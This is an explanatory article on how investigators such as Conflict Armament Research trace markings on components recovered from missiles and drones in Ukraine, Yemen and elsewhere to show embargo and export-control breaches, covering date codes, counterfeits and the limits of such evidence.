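# Tracing weapon components by their markings as evidence of embargo breaches, and whether the method could work for AI chips

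## What a component trace is and what it has to prove

A component trace is an inquiry into where one part of a recovered weapon, such as a microchip, voltage converter or engine, came from. Investigators read the marks on the part, ask the manufacturer who bought it, then ask each buyer in turn until they get no further answers. They do this mainly for weapons found with someone who had no right to them, such as an armed group under a United Nations embargo or a state to which other governments have banned electronics sales. Police have long traced guns from crimes in the same way, but investigators began using the method in wars, and on the electronics inside missiles and drones, more recently.

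On 22 April 2023, Ukrainian security forces recovered a Shahed-136, an Iranian-made drone that destroys itself when it hits its target, in eastern Ukraine. Ten days later, a team from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined the drone and found a DC–DC converter, an ordinary part that changes the voltage of direct current. According to CAR's *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (2023), the converter bore the mark of a company in China and a production date between 9 and 15 January 2023.

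So at most 103 days passed between the making of the converter and the recovery of the drone. In that time someone sold the part, someone built it into the drone, and the drone travelled to the front and flew. A weapon can't have been assembled before its newest dated part was made, so the converter's date also gives the earliest possible assembly date for the drone. The converter was the first part CAR had seen that was made after Russia began using Iranian drones in Ukraine, so the drone's builders could still get new foreign components at that point.

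An investigator still doesn't know whether the Chinese company made the converter or someone else printed its name there, who bought it, what the buyer said it was for, or which trader passed it to the people who built the drone. Nor does the investigator know whether anyone along the way broke a law, since converters like this one are commonly available and many such goods need no export licence.

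### Marks, records and requests

A serial number identifies a single item. All the items in a production batch share a lot code, and a date code gives the week, month or year of manufacture. Small chips are harder to trace because they usually carry a lot code or a date code and no serial number. A manufacturer that keeps good records can use a serial number to look up one sale, but it can only use a lot code to list everyone who bought from the batch, which may be one distributor or many.

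Ukraine has based its appeals to Western governments on this difference. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, who handles sanctions policy for the President of Ukraine, has said that Kyiv gave those governments hundreds of serial numbers from parts made by companies in their countries. CZ DEFENCE's *Sanctions Aren't Working?* points out that a company can use a serial number to look for the sales documents, distributor and end customer of a particular part. A company has little to check if it receives only a general complaint about Western chips in Russian missiles.

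That only works if the records exist. *A Case For Tracing*, CAR's review of its requests from 2015 to 2019, reports that records were no longer available in 30 per cent of attempted traces because the holder had destroyed or discarded them, declared them expired, or ceased to exist. Guns at least have a common standard, the United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace*, which member states adopted in 2005. It calls for every new weapon to carry the maker's name, the country of manufacture and a serial number. States are to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all others, including export records, for at least 20. But the instrument covers only small arms and light weapons, roughly those that one person or a small crew can carry, and not components such as voltage converters. Anyone who traces components therefore depends on the marks and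 records that manufacturers keep for their own commercial reasons.

Investigators send a trace request, a formal inquiry asking a manufacturer, trader or government who bought a marked item. Under the UN instrument, one state may send such a request to another, which should answer but may refuse on grounds such as national security or commercial confidentiality. CAR is a private body, and answering its requests is voluntary. In the five years its review covers, CAR sent 3,087 requests and received 1,238 replies, or 40 per cent.

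The requests are meant to locate the diversion, the point at which an item passed to a user or use that its authorised or declared sale did not cover. Gramizzi (2014), writing for the Belgian research institute GRIP, says tracing aims to establish when, where and in what context this happened. Under this definition, the original sale can be lawful. A firm can sell a converter to an electronics wholesaler in good faith, and the diversion may happen three owners later.

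### From a marked part to a breach

A full case that someone broke an embargo by way of a traced part makes six claims:

1. This is the item: the part under examination came out of this weapon.
2. This firm made it.
3. The firm sold it to this buyer.
4. It left the lawful trade at this point.
5. It reached the embargoed party after the embargo began.
6. This state or person is responsible.

A marking can be strong evidence of what an item is and who made it. But a chip on its own doesn't show that it came from a missile, so investigators photograph the part with its weapon and record the date and place. The name on a part may also be false. CAR has traced 81 components from North Korean missiles that struck Ukraine, and 42 of them were counterfeit or suspected counterfeits, according to Militarnyi's *CAR* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the group's findings. The share was 16 per cent for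 components from Iranian weapons and about 20 per cent for those from Russian ones. CAR has put the share of counterfeits among the whole weapons it traces at around two per cent, so experience with rifles is a poor guide to how far one can trust the logo on a chip. CAR's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* carefully describes the parts as ones that "bear the brands" of Western companies. The firm has to examine the photographs before anyone can say with confidence that it made the part.

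The markings on a part cannot identify its buyer, so an investigator has to find that name in the seller's records, and the next buyer's name in the first buyer's records. Drone engines show how quickly a part can leave lawful trade. CAR found German-made engines in drones used by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Middle East Forum recounts that one shipment of 21 engines went to Athens in June 2015 and ended up in Iran. An engine number and the maker's records could lead an investigator only as far as Athens. The onward journey to Iran left no mark on the engines, so proving it takes shipping papers, a reply from the Greek end or a witness.

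Investigators can sometimes work out where weapons were diverted even when sales records are missing. *Tracking the illicit traffic in weapons* (Lewis, 2016) describes how CAR compares the batch and serial numbers of weapons it has documented in different countries. Portable anti-aircraft missiles from smugglers and arms caches as far apart as Lebanon and Mali matched batches that its investigators had seen at one depot in the Fezzan, in southern Libya, which suggested that the missiles had been diverted from there. The comparison worked because investigators had been inside the depot and recorded the numbers, which they can seldom do at a distributor's warehouse.

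Timing is the only later claim that a mark may settle, or nearly settle. If a weapon was made after an embargo began, it must have reached the embargoed group after that date. For example, weapons seized from a dhow, a small trading vessel, in the Arabian Sea included a Quds-1 cruise missile of the type that the Houthis use, with serial number MC79042. According to the Washington Institute, a label in Farsi recorded that the missile had passed a test at an Iranian facility on 8 February 2019, nearly four years after the UN embargo on the Houthis began in April 2015. An earlier date would not rule out a breach, because a part made in 2010 could have arrived before the embargo began or long after.

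The last thing to prove is responsibility, which is partly a question of law. An investigator has to show what the rule required of a particular state or person, and what that state or person did or failed to do. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2018) found that missile remnants were of Iranian origin and had entered Yemen after the embargo began, and concluded that Iran was in non-compliance with the Security Council's resolution. CAR is more reserved about companies, and warns in its account of its methods that naming a manufacturer, distributor or country in its reports implies no wrongdoing unless the text specifies it.

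Not every case needs all six claims in full. When a whole missile comes from a state arsenal, there may have been no commercial sale, and so no questions about buyers or lawful trade. For a commercial chip inside that missile, those questions are usually the hardest part of the inquiry. Evidence from components is therefore often better at showing that a supply line exists than at showing who broke the law in running it.

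### UN embargoes and national export controls

An arms embargo is a ban on supplying weapons, and often related equipment, to a country or group. The UN Security Council imposes embargoes under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. It has used them more often than any other type of UN sanction (Vorrath 2024, *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny*). The Council's decisions bind every member state (WTO, *International export regulations and controls*). They apply to an individual trader through the law of whichever state has authority over that trader.

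An export control is a rule of national law that requires a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods to certain destinations, or forbids sending them at all. It binds those who come under that state's law, which can include foreign firms. The United States, for example, applies its controls to many American goods even when a foreign firm resells them abroad. A trader in another country may still be breaking no law of its own country. The two systems also overlap. Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges all states to have controls that keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, though these are still national controls that each state enforces. NTI's *United Nations Security Council (UNSC)* describes the committee that oversees this work.

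The war in Ukraine has produced cases of both kinds. UN sanctions forbid North Korea to export weapons and forbid other states to buy them, so a North Korean missile that Russia fires at Kharkiv is evidence of a breach of UN law. The UN Security Council has never put Russia under an arms embargo, and Russia, as a permanent member, could veto one. But after the full-scale invasion of February 2022, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom each restricted exports to Russia of electronics and other goods with both civil and military uses, as TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* recounts.

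*Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes a Ukrainian intelligence report on a jet-powered Geran-4 drone that fell over Kyiv Oblast in mid-August 2026. According to the report, the drone contained American and European parts only months old. If the dates on the parts are genuine, the parts left their factories years after the bans came in, which is strong evidence that parts still reach Russia despite the bans. No UN embargo applies to Russia's purchases of components, so the parts are not evidence that one was breached. Whether anyone broke American or European law depends on who sold the parts, from where, and with what knowledge.

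Who can make a finding depends on whether the rule is a UN embargo or a national export control. For a UN embargo, a panel of experts investigates and reports, and the Security Council and its committees decide how to respond. For a national control, the country's own licensing authority, customs service, prosecutors and courts make the finding, and they can demand documents and punish people. AI accelerators, the processors built for training and running AI models, fall under national controls, above all American ones, which require a licence to export them to some destinations. A UN panel would have no standing to make a finding about a diverted accelerator unless the recipient was under UN sanctions broad enough to cover computer hardware, as North Korea is.

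### CAR and the UN panels

James Bevan founded CAR in 2011, after leading the UN group that monitored sanctions on Côte d'Ivoire, according to The Cipher Brief's *James Bevan*. CAR sends small teams to work with local armies, police and peacekeepers, records the weapons they have captured, and traces some of them. Its database, iTrace, holds more than a million weapons, rounds of ammunition and related items. The European Union has funded iTrace since 2013 and renewed its support in March 2026 through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/612* (2026). The project document, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision in support of a global reporting mechanism* (2026), commits CAR to reporting on illicit weapons whatever their origin and whoever holds them. It also requires CAR to get a Council working party's approval before starting substantive work in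 a new country under the project, which matters when drawing conclusions from where CAR has and has not looked. If a state has not replied to a trace request, CAR must write that it "cannot pronounce on the legality of the transfer in question".

A UN panel of experts is a small group that the UN appoints to investigate and report on compliance with one set of Security Council sanctions. Its members are independent consultants, and the Council sets up each panel for a limited time (Small Arms Survey, *UN sanctions actors and bodies*). A panel cannot search premises or compel anyone to testify. It sends its conclusions to the sanctions committee, the body of Council members that oversees those sanctions. The committee is then responsible for acting on them (Small Arms Survey, *Background Information*). For example, the committee received the Yemen panel's 2025 report on 3 September and considered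 it on 3 October, and the panel sent it to the President of the Security Council with a letter dated 15 October (UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, *Letter dated 15 October 2025 from the Panel of Experts on Yemen*, 2025).

Pine (2025) reported in *UNSC Considers PoE Report Findings Ahead of Yemen Sanctions Vote* that the Council was due to vote by the middle of November on whether that panel would continue. Such votes can end a panel. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel on North Korea in March 2024, and the panel's mandate ran out on 30 April, while North Korean missiles were still landing in Ukraine. The sanctions on North Korea stayed in force without the UN experts who had investigated breaches of them.

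## Getting access to recovered weapons and recording them

In April 2024, two weeks before the UN panel on North Korea closed, three of its experts travelled to Kyiv to examine the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv on 2 January. CAR had already examined the same remains. Both groups needed permission from the Ukrainian government, which held the wreckage.

*A DPRK missile in Ukraine* (Sue, Brewer and Oliemans, 2026) describes where the wreckage had been. Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case, as they do after any missile attack, recorded the parts and moved them to Kyiv on 7 and 8 January. CAR's investigators photographed them on 10 and 11 January. By the time the UN experts came, the body of the missile was at a Ministry of Defence site and its electronics at a Ministry of Justice facility.

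### Agreement with the holder

CAR's teams go in when the local forces hosting them secure weapons or a site, and they do no undercover work. CAR also trains these hosts to identify weapons and handle evidence. The current project plan, the Council of the European Union's *iTrace Global Reporting Mechanism on Conventional Arms and Their Ammunition* (2026), allows for up to 40 training visits and 75 field deployments over three years, and lists better access for CAR's investigators among the expected results of the training. CAR has worked with Ukraine's national authorities since 2018, before the full-scale war began, according to Hayes (2025) in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, a paper published jointly with CAR.

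State laboratories usually get to the material first. The Citizen's *Ukraine's forensics experts trace foreign origins of Russian arms* describes dozens of missiles, shells and drones in the courtyard of a forensic institute in Kyiv. Leading experts at the state laboratory in Kharkiv have about 1,500 studies under way, whereas up to a hundred was once considered a heavy load (Ukrinform's *Wreckage*). An outside team sees what these institutions have collected, kept and had time to sort.

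This is why the chain of custody matters, the record of who has held an item of evidence since its recovery. By April, someone had cleaned parts of the Kharkiv missile's rocket motor, and a damaged piece of its rim was missing. Sue and colleagues could show how the motor had looked before only because CAR had photographed it in January. CAR's own record starts eight days after the strike, so accounting for the first week requires the Ukrainian case file. CAR also sometimes uses "chain of custody" to mean an item's supply history before its recovery.

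### Inspection, dismantling and photographs

Investigators first identify the weapon. *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024) reports that CAR measured the tail section at 110 cm across, against about 95 cm for Russia's similar Iskander missile, and compared the steering parts with those of an Iskander it documented the same week. The UN experts later reached the same identification by taking their own measurements, counting the bolts around the nozzle and comparing the wreckage with North Korean pictures of the factory.

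Someone has to take the weapon apart to reach the marks on its electronics. Ukrainian defence specialists dismantled downed Kalibr cruise missiles "down to the board" and checked each component, according to Defence Matters' *Russia Modifies Kalibr Missiles with Cluster Warheads and Imported Electronics, Ukraine Says*. Once a chip is off its board, only the record ties it to the weapon, so the useful photographs show the part on the board, the board in its unit and the unit in the weapon, as well as the marks close up. In its caption for the converter made in January 2023, CAR states that the part sat in the drone's air-data unit.

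CAR photographs every item and records the date and coordinates of each photograph. It may take the photographs far from where the weapon fell, as it did with the Kharkiv missile. Investigators also interview the forces that hold the items, and sometimes the fighters who used them, and copy any surviving packing lists, bills of lading and cargo manifests. In sensitive places, CAR uses local data collectors it has trained. A reader judging a case should check who took the photographs and who had the item before then.

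CAR uses pictures from social media only as background, because it often can't verify where they came from. Such pictures also usually don't show the internal and external marks needed for a trace. Marcus Wilson, speaking as CAR's managing director in Positive News' *The deadly weapon detectives*, adds that many weapons have so many variants that only close examination can tell them apart. Published pictures can still help with identification. CAR and the UN experts both used official North Korean photographs to learn what the missile looks like when intact, but they relied on physical inspection to identify what had landed in Kharkiv.

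### From the field record to publication

Investigators enter each item in the iTrace database. Its software, Lewis explains, grew out of work at the British police's bomb data centre, where officers compared the construction of bombs found in different places. Analysts used iTrace to match the anti-aircraft missiles to the Libyan depot, and they can also search it by technical features or transfer history. CAR doesn't trace every item, because some are untraceable and requests about all the others would overwhelm the companies and governments that have to answer them.

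CAR describes five stages of verification:

1. Field investigators document the item on site and identify a possible diversion. CAR may send another mission if the case needs one.
2. Analysts go through the case with the investigators and look for inconsistencies.
3. Where relevant, CAR sends a trace request to a government or the manufacturer.
4. CAR considers any objections that governments raise within 28 days, then decides whether to release the case. It may repeat the earlier stages first.
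5. After release, anyone involved may contest the case or add information. CAR may take the case off public view while it resolves the dispute.

Only four of these stages come before publication, although CAR elsewhere says all five do. The EU project plan adds two more checks before publication. CAR summarises each reply to a trace request and gives the respondent 28 days to suggest changes to the summary. It also gives 14 days' notice to every party that a report discusses in substance. The waiting periods total ten weeks if they all run in full, one after another. A reply that names the next buyer starts a new request. These checks give companies and governments a fair chance to correct mistakes, but none has an outside examiner look at the item again, so an error in the field record could survive unless a respondent noticed it.

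Under the same plan, CAR may not publish or mention an item for 28 days after sending a trace request. It also covers unique marks in many of the photographs it publishes. Its captions say only that this follows its "tracing methodology", but publishing a lot code could warn the trader who diverted the part, who might then destroy or rewrite the sales records. It would also let someone with no real knowledge of the sale claim a match. However, outsiders can't check the trace without the marks. CAR was still withholding the unique marks on the January 2023 converter in September 2025, more than two years after it examined the drone.

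### What debris, shipments and stockpiles preserve

Debris from an attack is good evidence that the weapon was used, and when, but weaker evidence of who fired it. The UN experts in Kyiv could not independently establish where the Kharkiv missile was launched or by whom, and relied on Ukrainian information about its trajectory to place the launch in Russia. An impact also destroys packaging and papers and breaks up much of the weapon, though the electronics often survive surprisingly well. CAR found almost 800 intact components in one Russian Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukrainian forces recovered in August 2024.

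A seized shipment can include undamaged goods, crates, labels and shipping papers that an explosion would have destroyed. But the seizure stops the goods before they reach the recipient. In June 2026 a counter-terrorism unit in Aden photographed material, probably for making missiles, aboard the container ship CMA CGM Verdi. Militarnyi's *Yemeni Houthis Set Up Missile and Drone Production Using Chinese Components* (2026) reports that such components enter Yemen as commercial goods. The consignee named on such a cargo may be an ordinary trader or a false name. To show that the goods were meant for the Houthis, an investigator needs other evidence, such as testimony, messages between the traders, or matching parts in weapons the group has already used.

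A captured stockpile is the best evidence of possession. When Iraqi forces took Islamic State's stores in Mosul, CAR's teams could record weapons alongside the materials for making them, down to barrels of aluminium paste. But possession doesn't show how the group got its weapons. According to Positive News, Islamic State had looted most of them from the Iraqi and Syrian armies, while foreign governments, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, had originally supplied others to Syrian opposition groups. A large collection sometimes contains clues to this history that a single weapon would not. In north-east Syria, CAR found the same added mark on various weapons recovered from Islamic State after three prison breaks. It concluded that the same holder had once had them all, and it believes this was the Syrian National Army, an alliance of Turkish-backed armed groups.

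### The sample from Ukraine

Between February 2022 and 2025, CAR inspected hundreds of Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons in Ukraine and documented well over 12,000 components. CAR notes that its teams reach only a portion of the recovered material, that the condition of the remains varies greatly, and that the teams can't always compare components from one weapon to the next. Its percentages therefore describe only the parts that investigators could examine, not the full contents of a missile or everything Russia has fired.

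The sample is also uneven. By April 2025 CAR had documented 18 Kh-101 cruise missiles but only one Oreshnik, a newer ballistic missile. Many parts also have no identifiable origin. In a set of 3,211 components from Russian weapons, Hayes puts the Russian-made share at 36 per cent for missiles and 7 per cent for drones. The origin is unknown for 11 per cent of the missile parts and 25 per cent of the drone parts. Even if every unidentified drone part were Russian, the drones' share would rise only to 32 per cent, so the finding that the missiles in this sample relied more on Russian parts is fairly safe. The 7 per cent figure is much less certain. Calculations like this cannot correct for parts that burned or that CAR never saw.

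Ukraine keeps its own catalogue, which by August 2026 listed 5,816 foreign parts from 202 Russian weapons systems, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. The total excludes Russian-made parts, so it can't be used to work out what share of a weapon is foreign.

### Planting, selection and CAR's funders

Ukraine is at war with Russia and wants tighter sanctions, so it has a motive to plant evidence or to show investigators only what helps its case. In June 2024 Russia's ambassador to the UN dismissed the experts' report on the Kharkiv missile as "classic made-to-order material" and said it was full of procedural errors. Two of the three people who wrote the 2026 paper defending the report's conclusions took part in the inspection, so they are hardly neutral, although the third is an independent specialist on North Korean weapons.

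A whole missile would be very hard to fake. The wreckage matched North Korean factory pictures in its dimensions, bolts and fittings, and the UN experts looked for signs of Russian manufacture and found none. Adding a few Western chips to a box of genuine debris would be far easier. Direct inspection guards against this best when the parts are still soldered to boards inside a damaged unit. CAR and the UN experts examined wreckage from the same custodian, so their agreement supports their conclusions about the missile more than Ukraine's account of how it was recovered.

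Repeated finds make a single mistake or a single planted item less plausible. CAR's *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024) covers the remains of four more missiles from separate attacks in July and August of that year, and CAR had examined 11 by September 2026, according to Militarnyi. Ukraine also handled these remains, so finds from other countries are a stronger check. In 2023 CAR found a Japanese-made component in a Shahed-136 in Ukraine. The UN panel on Yemen had seen the same model of component in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019, a find that Ukraine could hardly have arranged. The manufacturer helped CAR establish that the parts belonged to one production batch, which had gone to a Hong Kong company in 2017.

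Manufacturers can also expose false marks, and whoever holds the recovered weapon does not control their sales records. But a manufacturer can confirm only that it made and sold a part, so it would give the same confirmation for a genuine chip that someone had bought and planted in the debris.

Selective disclosure is harder to rule out than planted parts, because a holder can mislead with real parts by withholding others. NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption organisation, used data from Ukrainian military experts to report that the remains of two Oreshnik missiles contained mostly Russian and Belarusian semiconductors. This is some evidence that the experts weren't selecting parts only to embarrass Western companies, since they would then have had little reason to share these findings. But NAKO relied on the experts' examinations, so we can't tell from its report whether they passed on everything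 they found.

CAR's funding raises a separate concern. The EU is paying €6 million of the €8.4 million budget for the current phase of iTrace, and CAR and the German Foreign Office are covering the rest. CAR carries out the project "under the responsibility" of the EU's foreign policy chief and reports every quarter, and an outside evaluator will assess its impact (Council of the European Union). The work also supports the EU's own sanctions on Russia, and the plan provides for coordination with member states to "manage sensitivities".

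CAR has nevertheless published findings that must have been unwelcome to its funders, including that nearly a third of the weapons Islamic State used in battle were made in the EU. The funding probably influences where CAR looks more than what it records. iTrace gives priority to countries of particular concern to EU members, and Russia is not among the more than 40 countries where it has operated. CAR's teams in Ukraine see what Russia has fired, but they have no similar access to weapons that Russian forces have captured, so their data can't be used to compare how the two sides get their parts.

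## Reading the marks to establish maker and date

Once investigators have photographed a weapon and recorded where it came from, they read its marks to find out who made it, who made its parts, and when.

### From the missile body to the microchip

The body of a missile usually has its own production number. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile carries 13 digits, and CAR's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022) explains that the organisation's investigators infer the date of manufacture from them. The numbers on two Kh-101s that hit Kyiv on 23 November 2022 indicated that one was made between July and September of that year and the other in October or November, so the newer missile was at most 53 days old.

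*Data From Downed Kh-101 ALCMs*, a table that the Washington think tank FDD compiled from photographs, gives the middle digits of both numbers as 33208 on one missile and 34210 on the other. These fit CAR's dates if the second of these five digits is the quarter and the third is the last digit of the year.

Russia later disguised the numbers. LB.ua's *Defense Express* (2024) reports that Ukrainian defence analysts deciphered the encrypted serial number on one Kh-101 as the last quarter of 2023. In RUSI's *Russia Caught Trying to Conceal Key Detail About Its Cruise Missiles*, Gary Somerville suggests that Moscow may want to hide how fast it makes missiles compared with how fast it fires them. The number on the Kh-101 that hit the Okhmatdyt children's hospital in Kyiv on 8 July 2024 began 31526379, which under the old pattern would indicate an impossible seventh quarter. CAR still concluded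 that the missile was at most three months old and perhaps only eight days old, according to 112.ua's *The Russian missile that hit "Okhmatdyt" could have been manufactured just days*. That range fits the second quarter of 2024, which ended eight days before the strike.

A deciphered number is weaker evidence than an openly written one, so investigators need to check it against the dated parts inside the missile. The two agreed for the Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukraine recovered in August 2024. Hayes reports that marks on the missile date its production to between April and June of that year, and that several of its Russian and Belarusian components were made in the few months before.

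Units inside the missile, such as a gyroscope or a steering motor, often have serial numbers too. Popular Science's *Iran built a guided missile in a drone's body for rebels* describes two gyroscopes with serial numbers within 80 of each other, one from a surveillance drone in Iraq and the other from a Qasef-1, a drone the Houthis use in Yemen. Numbers that close suggest a single purchase, but only the seller's records can confirm it, because a factory may send neighbouring units to different customers.

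Whoever packs or assembles a weapon may add labels. The missile parts that Yemeni forces seized aboard the vessel Al Sherwa in June 2025 had coded labels matching each part to a missile type. The codes used Iranian names for the missiles, such as "358" for one that the Houthis call "Saqr", according to The Jerusalem Post. Those labels are better evidence of who prepared the shipment than the brands on the chips inside.

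A circuit board usually has its designer's part number and revision printed on it, and often the mark of the factory that made the bare board. Some also have a serial number sticker. The chips soldered to the board have room for only a few characters. Microchip, an American chipmaker, prints the part number, the year, the week and a short traceability code. The code on chips from Lattice Semiconductor, another American firm, ends in the inspection lot number, according to the company's *How does one interpret the lotcode/datacode marking on Lattice Devices?*. Neither company's standard marking includes a number for the individual chip.

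Manufacturers have had little reason to give each chip its own number. Spleeters told senators on CAR's behalf that manufacturers sell chips "by the millions" and seldom see past the first one or two layers of distributors (*Testimony before the United States Senate*, 2024). If some chips fail, the manufacturer needs to know which others went through the same process, and a lot code is enough for that. Numbering each chip would mean printing a different mark on every one and storing a matching record.

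Some manufacturers mark each chip individually for customers who will pay for it. UTAC's *Die Level Traceability Application Note* (2023) describes how the company, which packages chips for other firms, records each chip's position on its silicon wafer and can then print a unique two-dimensional barcode on the finished package. Carmakers are obvious customers, since they generally want a report on a failed part in under ten days, according to Amkor's *Adding Value with Unit Level Traceability (ULT) in Automotive Packaging* (2020). SEMI's *Specification for Device Marking* provides an industry standard for such marks. So chips could have serial numbers, but the ordinary ones that end up in missiles mostly don't. In January 2025 CAR asked an EU-based company about a signal relay from a North Korean missile. Hayes recounts that the company said it couldn't control where such parts went, partly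 because they were mass-produced without serial numbers.

### Decoding a date code

The most common date code has four digits, two for the year and two for the week. Under the Electronic Components Industry Association's guideline (ECIA, 2015), 2302 means the second week of 2023. The converter in the Shahed drone from eastern Ukraine would have this code if its maker used this format, but CAR has withheld the actual marks.

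Even a code this simple can stand for different dates, depending on which calendar the maker used. ECIA starts its weeks on a Sunday, so its second week of 2023 ran from 8 to 14 January. Weeks in the international standard calendar start on a Monday, which gives 9 to 15 January, the dates CAR published for the converter. TT Electronics, which makes components in Britain, uses the international weeks, while Microchip counts the week containing 1 January as the first. A day's difference hardly matters for a drone recovered in April, but it could matter if a sanction took effect in the week shown by the code.

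Smaller chips often have shorter and less obvious codes. Infineon's *FLASH Memory*, a support page from the German chipmaker, decodes the mark 027BB135 as follows:

- 0 is the last digit of the year, here 2020.
- 27 is the week.
- The first B means that Infineon assembled the chip in Bangkok.
- The second B means that it marked and packed the chip there too.
- 135 is a running sequence number.

But the date code on a chip from 2010 would also start with 0. Infineon tells customers to determine the decade from the shipping label, which gives the date when the chip was sealed in its package. Here the label reads 1949, or week 49 of 2019. The factory therefore marked the chip about 30 weeks after sealing it, so "made in week 27" would be imprecise. ECIA's guideline lets each manufacturer choose whether its date code refers to fabrication, packaging or inspection.

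Components recovered from wreckage have no shipping label to confirm their date, so the investigator has to ask the manufacturer or find out when the model went on sale. On the support forum of the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics, a user, igamoso (2022), asked about a chip launched in 2012, and a moderator used the launch date to interpret its codes. The code 101 had to mean the first week of 2021, since the chip did not exist in 2011. But 209 could mean week 9 of either 2012 or 2022. If a chip marked 209 were the newest in a missile, the choice between those years would change the missile's earliest possible assembly date by ten years.

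The precision of date codes also varies, sometimes within a single company. Texas Instruments told a forum user that 04C4CDT meant April 2020, followed by an assembly number and a letter for the assembly site. According to a company marking guide, the date code on some other chips covers a six-week period, and the smallest chips carry a single letter that identifies one six-week period within three years. An investigator therefore needs the decoding guide for the particular product, and should not report a specific day when the code gives only a month.

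### The missile that hit Kharkiv

The missile that struck Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 shows how much an investigator can learn before anyone replies to a trace request. CAR's team had the rocket motor and the tail section, which had lost its fins. CAR concluded that the missile was North Korean from four features:

- The jet vane actuators, which steer the missile by deflecting its exhaust, differed in size, shape and construction from those on Russia's Iskander.
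- A disc at the front of the motor, around the igniter, had 20 evenly spaced bolts. The same pattern appears in official North Korean photographs from the February 11 plant, which reportedly assembles these missiles.
- A label on a barometer had a handwritten Korean letter, "ㅈ".
- The number 112 was stamped on all four actuators and inside the motor, and written on a battery label.

Only the letter and the number are marks in the usual sense. The letter alone would be weak evidence, because a barometer can come from anywhere and the team saw no Korean writing on other components. The actuators and bolts are stronger evidence, because they are part of the missile's structure and one of them matches pictures that North Korea released.

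The number 112 may refer to the plant, which is named after 11 February, or to 2023, which is year 112 in North Korea's Juche calendar. Both readings point to North Korea, so the ambiguity does not weaken the identification, but the number alone cannot date the missile. Finding 113 in the same places on missiles from 2024 would favour the calendar reading, while finding 112 would favour the plant.

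CAR also had to rule out the possibility that Russia had fired its own Iskander. The Kharkiv missile's tail was about 15 cm wider than an Iskander's, too large a difference to blame on damage or a careless measurement. CAR could not tell from the remains whether the missile was a KN-23 or a KN-24, but the UN embargo covers both of these North Korean models, which entered service around 2020.

CAR's investigators returned to examine the electronics on 27 January and 1 February. Most of what they found belonged to the navigation system. CAR counted more than 290 foreign components of 50 models, with the marks of 26 companies based in eight jurisdictions: China, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United States. Companies incorporated in the United States accounted for 75 per cent of the components, European companies for 16 per cent and Asian companies for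 9 per cent.

These percentages describe one missile's surviving electronics, sorted by the brand on each part. CAR warned at the time that its findings might change once the companies replied. According to Hayes, the share with American brands was 48 per cent across all the North Korean missiles that CAR had documented by April 2025, so the first missile was not representative of the rest. The finding that North Korea depends on foreign electronics has held up better, as CAR has still found no evidence that the country makes its own chips for these weapons.

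### How the newest part dates a weapon

Half of the components from Kharkiv had date codes that CAR could identify, and more than 75 per cent of those codes were from 2021 to 2023. CAR concluded that North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023.

The newest part sets this limit, as it did for the Shahed drone, and the attack sets the other. If the parts of a weapon have the dates *d*₁ to *d*ₙ and the attack took place on date *R*, the assembly date *A* lies between the two:

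max(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) ≤ *A* ≤ *R*

For the Kharkiv missile, those limits are March 2023 and 2 January 2024. Within about ten months, North Korea finished the missile and transferred it to Russia, which fired it. The transfer therefore came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The dates also show that North Korea was still obtaining new foreign electronics more than 16 years after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on it in 2006.

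Further evidence could move the missile's earliest possible assembly date later than March 2023, but not earlier, unless CAR misread the newest code or the part carrying it was added after the missile was first built. The undated half of the Kharkiv components, or the electronics destroyed in the explosion, may have included a part from the summer of 2023. Finding such a part would narrow the gap between the earliest assembly date and the attack.

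Old parts, by contrast, are almost no help in dating a weapon, because factories keep stocks and distributors sell chips that have sat in warehouses for years. The Kh-69 from August 2024, which Russia built that year, contained components from as far back as 2009. FDD's table of Kh-101s includes one that Ukraine downed in September 2022, which contained a part dated December 2016. FDD rightly concludes only that Russia made the missile no earlier than December 2016. An investigator who averaged the parts' dates, or used the most common year, would usually overestimate a weapon's age.

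The Shahed converter leaves a much narrower gap, at most 103 days, but that figure depends on a single part. If the converter replaced a faulty one in an older drone, its date would show only when the repair could have taken place. This is unlikely, because three months is little time for a drone to go into storage, develop a fault and get a new part, but one dated part can't rule it out.

This problem is smaller for the Kharkiv missile because, by CAR's rounded figures, about 110 of its components dated from 2021 or later. One replaced part or misread code would not be enough to make an old missile look new, since someone would have had to replace a large part of the navigation system. An investigator who reports an earliest assembly date should also give the next-newest dates and say which units the parts came from, so that readers can see how much the date depends on one chip.

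A date on the missile's body can show how long the finished weapon waited before someone fired it, which components can't. In November 2023 CAR examined seven more Kh-101s and compared their production numbers with the dates of the attacks. Russia had used three within two months of production and another three within three months, which CAR took as a likely sign of strain in production and supply. Other missiles had waited much longer, including one that was about four years old when it hit Kyiv in June 2022.

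### Counterfeit parts

More than half of the components that CAR has traced from North Korean missiles were counterfeit or suspected counterfeits, so American firms did not necessarily make three-quarters of the Kharkiv components.

An investigator can catch some counterfeits by comparing the marks with the manufacturer's guide. The week number may be impossible, the date may fall before the model's launch, or the site letter may belong to a plant that never assembled that chip. A careful counterfeiter will avoid these mistakes by copying a genuine code. The investigator then has to send photographs to the branded manufacturer, which can check the lettering and look for the lot in its production records. Hayes reports that CAR has confirmed counterfeits with manufacturers in this way. A laboratory can also open the package and compare the silicon with that of a genuine chip, but this destroys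 the part.

Such confirmation is slow and often never comes. By February 2024 CAR had sent more than a thousand trace requests about weapons from Ukraine and received more than 350 responses, according to Spleeters.

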